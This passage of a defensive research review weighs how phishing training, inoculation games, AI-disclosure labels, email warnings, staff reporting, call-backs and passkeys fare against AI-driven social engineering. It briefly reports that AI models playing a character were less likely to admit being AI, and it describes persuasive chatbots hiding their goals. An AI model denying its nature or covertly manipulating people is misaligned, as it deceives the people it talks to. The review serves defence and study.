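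This evidence doesn't include the strongest personal predictor in phishing research, which is whether someone has complied before. Many people in the political experiments had several conversations, so researchers could check whether those whose opinions changed most in one conversation also changed most in the next. Even so, a change of opinion would be a poor proxy for giving away a password. A better test would be to recruit employees with known phishing records for a study like the one by Gressel and colleagues, and see whether frequent clickers are also more likely to do what a friendly stranger asks after a week of conversation.

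## Whether existing defences would hold against AI attackers

Most defences against social engineering rely on something the attacker can't do or lacks the resources to do, such as writing fluently, sending each target a different message or answering another person's phone. AI removes some of these limits but not others.

### Errors and urgency

Security courses teach people to look for bad spelling, clumsy grammar and pressure to act quickly. This helps against attackers who write badly or need a fast answer. Language models write fluently at very little cost, so good writing is no longer a sign of an honest sender.

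Attackers don't need urgency either. The most successful lure at UC San Diego Health simply announced new vacation rules, and an AI that can chat with someone for a week needs urgency even less. At Braunschweig, recipients of personalised AI-written emails told Czybik and colleagues that they had felt little pressure to click, although only 19 people completed the survey.

Some signs of phishing don't depend on how well the email is written. A fluent email still needs a sender's address and often a link, and an attacker who has not broken into a genuine account usually has to use imitation addresses and links. Factual errors also expose phishing emails, but better research on targets should make these errors rarer.

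*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) tested a course designed to address AI-written phishing. It randomly assigned 51 students to that course, a commercial course or no training, then gave them a 25-question quiz. The average scores were 93%, 85% and 82%, respectively. The new course's lead over no training was about three questions, on a quiz taken immediately after 30 minutes of learning. Many of the Swiss employees who failed phishing tests could describe the usual warning signs, so a good quiz score may not be a reliable guide to how well someone spots phishing in a busy inbox.

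No field trial seems to have trained staff on personalised AI-written emails and then tested them with new ones, although Czybik and colleagues recommend such training.

### Practice against manipulation tactics

Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulation and explains the tactics before they meet a real attack. It should still work against AI if new attacks rely on old tactics, such as false authority or a small request that leads to a larger one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which people also became more resistant to arguments that the treatment had not covered. This broader resistance would be useful against an attacker who writes a new message each time.

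In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested this approach on scams with 3,000 people in India. They randomly assigned participants to a 15-minute game about scam tactics, ordinary safety videos and tips, or an unrelated game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine scenarios. The scam game improved people's ability to identify scams more than the ordinary advice did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Players also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this wariness had worn off by the follow-up.

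That is the pattern one would hope for, but the follow-up had no untreated group because it recontacted only people who had received the scam game or the advice. People may also have remembered some of the answers, since the two versions of the test used the same storylines and differed only in appearance.

*A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) describes an experiment by Robb and Wendel (2023) in which inoculation helped people detect emails from a fake government agency better than general tips did.

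People can also practise dealing with scams by chatting with a language model. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, gave 144 people aged 50 or over in China the same reading material about fraud. One group then chatted with a model playing a scammer, and a second tried to talk a model playing a victim out of falling for a scam. A third group read a scam conversation, and a control group read only the original material. The two groups that chatted were better than the control group at identifying the tactics in a new conversation.

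About a month later, 84 people returned and the groups no longer differed significantly. The trained groups had kept their scores while the control group's had risen slightly, so it is unclear whether the benefit had gone or the sample was too small to show it. The test included no legitimate conversations, so it could not distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. The practice scammer was also gentler than a real one, because it kept to a fixed list of tactics and stopped pushing when people showed no interest.

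Recognising a tactic does not always lead to a better decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most research on inoculation uses static material such as social media posts, so its findings may not apply to conversations in which most of what the other party says is helpful.

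Deng and colleagues cite one encouraging field experiment, by the US organisation AARP, in which people who had advised others against fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible to scams themselves.

### A general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a language model that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such models can sound confident, may have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

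The figure of about half depends partly on how the researchers averaged the results. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no notice.

These participants also read the notice minutes before they needed it. An attacker can wait until a warning's effect has faded, or approach people who have never seen one. People often make mistakes even after a recent warning. Staff at Braunschweig clicked on 10.4% of AI-personalised emails soon after a briefing, and 31% of the students in Irvine complied with a caller's request despite knowing a scam call was coming.

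### Knowing that the speaker is AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This protects people from manipulation only if attackers obey the rule and knowing this changes how people act.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people they are talking to an AI makes it less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of an AI label on the persuasiveness of written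 messages, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

Participants in the chatbot experiment probably learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of them knew that they had been talking to an AI, including those who saw no label.

Disclosure has made more difference in phone calls, where people may assume that the caller is human. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales by 80%, but the drop was smaller if the AI identified itself later in the call or if the customer had used AI before. The effect may therefore have shrunk as AI has become familiar. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found that disclosure reduced the response rate by only about 11% among 11,000 Chinese truck drivers who received calls about freight. Adding filler words and interjections to the AI's speech offset some of the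 loss.

Telling people that a chatbot has a motive to persuade them may not change what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without any disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% of those who got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels on the books. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 percentage points. The participants were choosing a free book and had little reason to resist, so a warning might matter more when a bad choice is expensive.

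A scammer would disclose nothing, and asking the caller whether it is an AI is not a reliable test. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that AI models were less likely to admit being AI when their instructions described the character they were playing at greater length, even if those instructions did not mention how to answer the question. The effect of revealing the attacker's aim may be the more useful finding for defence. Software on the target's phone or computer could try to reveal that aim without the attacker's cooperation, but it would have to infer the aim correctly.

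### Warnings on suspicious emails

Mail filters let through some suspicious emails that may not be malicious, and many mail programs put a warning on them. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, the company randomly assigned employees to see a short warning, a detailed warning or no warning on the simulated phishing emails. The detailed warning listed reasons for suspicion, such as a link that led somewhere other than the address it displayed.

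| Warning | Clicks | Click rate | Dangerous actions | Rate of dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 | 2.3% |

The rates assume that each group received a third of the 117,864 emails. A short warning lowered the click rate by about six and a half percentage points, several times the benefit of training in San Diego. The reasons in the detailed warning added little, and the difference was not significant.

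The warnings may have a smaller effect in ordinary use. The company put them on every simulated attack but not on the genuine emails that its filter flagged as suspicious, so employees could learn that a warning meant a phishing test. In normal use, warnings would sometimes appear on harmless emails from customers, and people would gradually take them less seriously.

The defence also needs software that can recognise a suspicious email. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from their experiment. They had exempted their mail server from the spam filter for the exercise, so the figure is informative only if the exemption did not apply to this test. Still, a filter could plausibly struggle with fluent emails that are each worded differently.

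If warnings work as well as they did in the company study, the click rate would be 3.6% for emails the filter flags and 10.1% for those it misses. The overall rate would be about 6.8% if the filter flagged half of an attacker's emails, and 10.1% if it flagged none. AI therefore threatens this defence mainly by evading the filter, not by making people ignore the warning. Filters that check the sender's address, the domain's age and the link's destination should hold up better than those that look for suspicious language.

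Defenders can use language models too. *APOLLO* (2024) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to classify emails and explain the danger. People found its warnings clearer and more trustworthy than ones written by hand, but the study did not measure clicks. Since the detailed warnings in the company study did little better than the short ones, a better explanation may not prevent many more clicks. Timing could matter more, because *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when interrupted during another task.

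### Reports from staff

The same company gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Those in the study reported 11,035 of the simulated emails, or 9.4%. Office staff reported 22% of theirs, and branch staff 7.6%. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months.

Even a low reporting rate can protect a large group, because one report is enough to identify a message that many people have received. If each recipient has a 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% with ten recipients and more than 99.9% with a hundred. Once someone reports the message, the security team can delete the remaining copies and block the link.

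Speed matters because some recipients will click before the team acts. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". At the 10% rate, the chance of a report within five minutes is about 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

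The security team could keep up with the reports. Employees were right about 68% of the time, and an automatic system dealt with most of their mistakes, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for a person to examine. During the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The company searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails in total, an average of 114 each, so a single report could have protected more than a hundred other people.

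Lain and colleagues also conclude that praising people for correct reports encouraged them to report more. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the praised group included only people who had correctly reported at least one malicious email. Frequent reporters were more likely to be in that group whether or not praise had any effect.

Reporting a phishing email can protect other people who received the same one, but AI can write a different email for each person. If all 114 people receive different emails, a report removes only the one that the reporter had already recognised, and the other 113 people still have to protect themselves. The reporting rate may also fall, since the working adults surveyed by Francia and colleagues were less inclined to report the most detailed emails.

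Reports would still have some value. An attacker who writes thousands of different emails may send them from a few domains or direct victims to the same server, and a security team can search for these shared features even when the wording differs. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their emails by the invented senders' names alone, because the names recurred. However, an attacker can buy more domains. Reports from people who have already given away a password would also help, because the team can lock the account before the attacker does much damage.

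Fewer of these defences work outside email. A phone call or a private chat leaves no copy on the employer's mail server, and the first week of a friendly conversation may contain nothing to report.

### Less public information

Removing personal details from public websites hinders an attacker who needs those details and can't get them elsewhere. Judging by the click rates at Braunschweig, forcing attackers to use generic emails would prevent at most about 4.5 clicks per 100 emails, and probably fewer because the personalised emails also differed in topic from the generic ones.

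Universities and public bodies often have to publish names, roles and email addresses, so Czybik and colleagues recommend removing only unnecessary details. The names of colleagues and current projects seem the best details to remove, because adding them made the largest difference in the survey of working adults. But an AI that holds a conversation can ask what someone is working on. Removing these details might make the first message less convincing but do little to protect a person who replies.

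### Twenty people and one click

An attacker often needs only one person to comply. Suppose 20 people each receive one message, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one click is 88%.

| Situation | Click rate | Chance that at least one of 20 people clicks |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 10% | 88% |
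| Training cuts the odds by 9.5% | 9.1% | 85% |
| Emails as weak as the generic ones at Braunschweig | 3.9% | 55% |
| Short warning, as effective as in the company study | 3.6% | 52% |

Training with the effect found in San Diego would barely lower the 88% chance of at least one click. Even with a warning that prevents nearly two-thirds of clicks, the attacker would have a roughly even chance of getting one. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a click rate of about 0.5%, less than a third of the rate for the weakest lure in San Diego. If the attacker sent each person a second message, and the click rate stayed at the original 10%, the chance of at least one click would rise from 88% to over 98%.

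People's responses are not fully independent. Colleagues may warn each other, which lowers the chance of a click. A real policy change that week could make a fake announcement convincing to everyone at once. Clicks would then cluster, so more attacks would get no clicks at all for the same average click rate. A click does not necessarily lead to a breach, and the harm depends on what the attacker can do next, which is what the remaining defences act on.

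### Call-backs and second approvals

Calling back means ending the conversation and contacting the supposed sender on a number from an independent record, such as a supplier's original contract. It works as long as the attacker does not control the real person's phone. This holds even if the attacker clones a finance director's voice perfectly, because the employee who calls back reaches the real director.

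An employee who calls to verify a request must not use a number from the suspicious message, because an AI voice could answer it convincingly at any hour. Attackers can also sometimes take over a phone number or persuade the employee that there is no time to call. The larger weakness is that people rarely check, as the laboratory task described earlier showed. A rule requiring a call for every change of bank details avoids this problem, because nobody has to become suspicious first.

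Requiring a second person to approve a payment stops fraud only if the attacker fails to deceive at least one of the two. If each employee would approve a fraudulent payment 10% of the time and their judgements are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. But if the second person trusts the first and approves half of the fraudulent payments the first has approved, the rate is 5%. AI makes it easier to deceive the second person too, for example with a matching email or call. The second approver therefore needs to check the request against the organisation's own records, rather than rely on a colleague's belief that it is real.

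None of the experiments discussed so far measured how much fraud these two procedures prevent. The argument for them is based on what an attacker would have to do to get past them. Organisations could test this argument by including payment requests in their simulated attacks.

### Logins that a fake site cannot reuse

A password or a six-digit code is information that a person can type into any page. A fake site can pass it on to the real one while it is still valid. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this by involving the site's address in the login:

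1. When someone registers, their device creates a pair of matching keys for that site. The site stores the public key, and the device keeps the private key secret.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the page, and the device uses the private key for that address to sign the number.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature.

A fake site has a different address, so the device will not produce a signature that the real site accepts. The user also has no code to read out or type in. This holds even if the attacker uses better writing, cloned voices or longer conversations.

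Attackers can still look for a way around a secure login method. An account may accept a password as a fallback, or a helpdesk may reset access for a persuasive caller, so those procedures also need protection. Attackers can also use malicious software on the device. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, for all critical services. The choice of method matters because a fake site can relay some of these proofs, such as codes sent by text message. Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting what each account can reach, so that one compromised employee does not expose the whole organisation.

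### What still depends on judgement

The results of the scam game and the short notices make a stronger case for improving human judgement than the results of ordinary phishing training do. Training for AI attacks has hardly been tested properly, so it is too early to conclude that it can't work. Someone who becomes suspicious can also stop an attack that no filter recognises.

An organisation that relies on people's judgement needs nearly everyone to be right nearly every time, while the attacker can keep trying. For logins and large payments, it is better to assume that someone will believe the message and to ensure that this alone cannot cause serious harm. Training then helps by reducing the number of incidents, and the organisation can tolerate the cases where training fails.

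People at home have fewer such safeguards. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim logs in to their real bank account and willingly sends the money. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the right person has logged in, and usually nobody else has to approve the payment. If the victim calls the new friend's number to check, they reach the scammer. Unless the bank or a relative intervenes, only the victim's own judgement can stop the payment.
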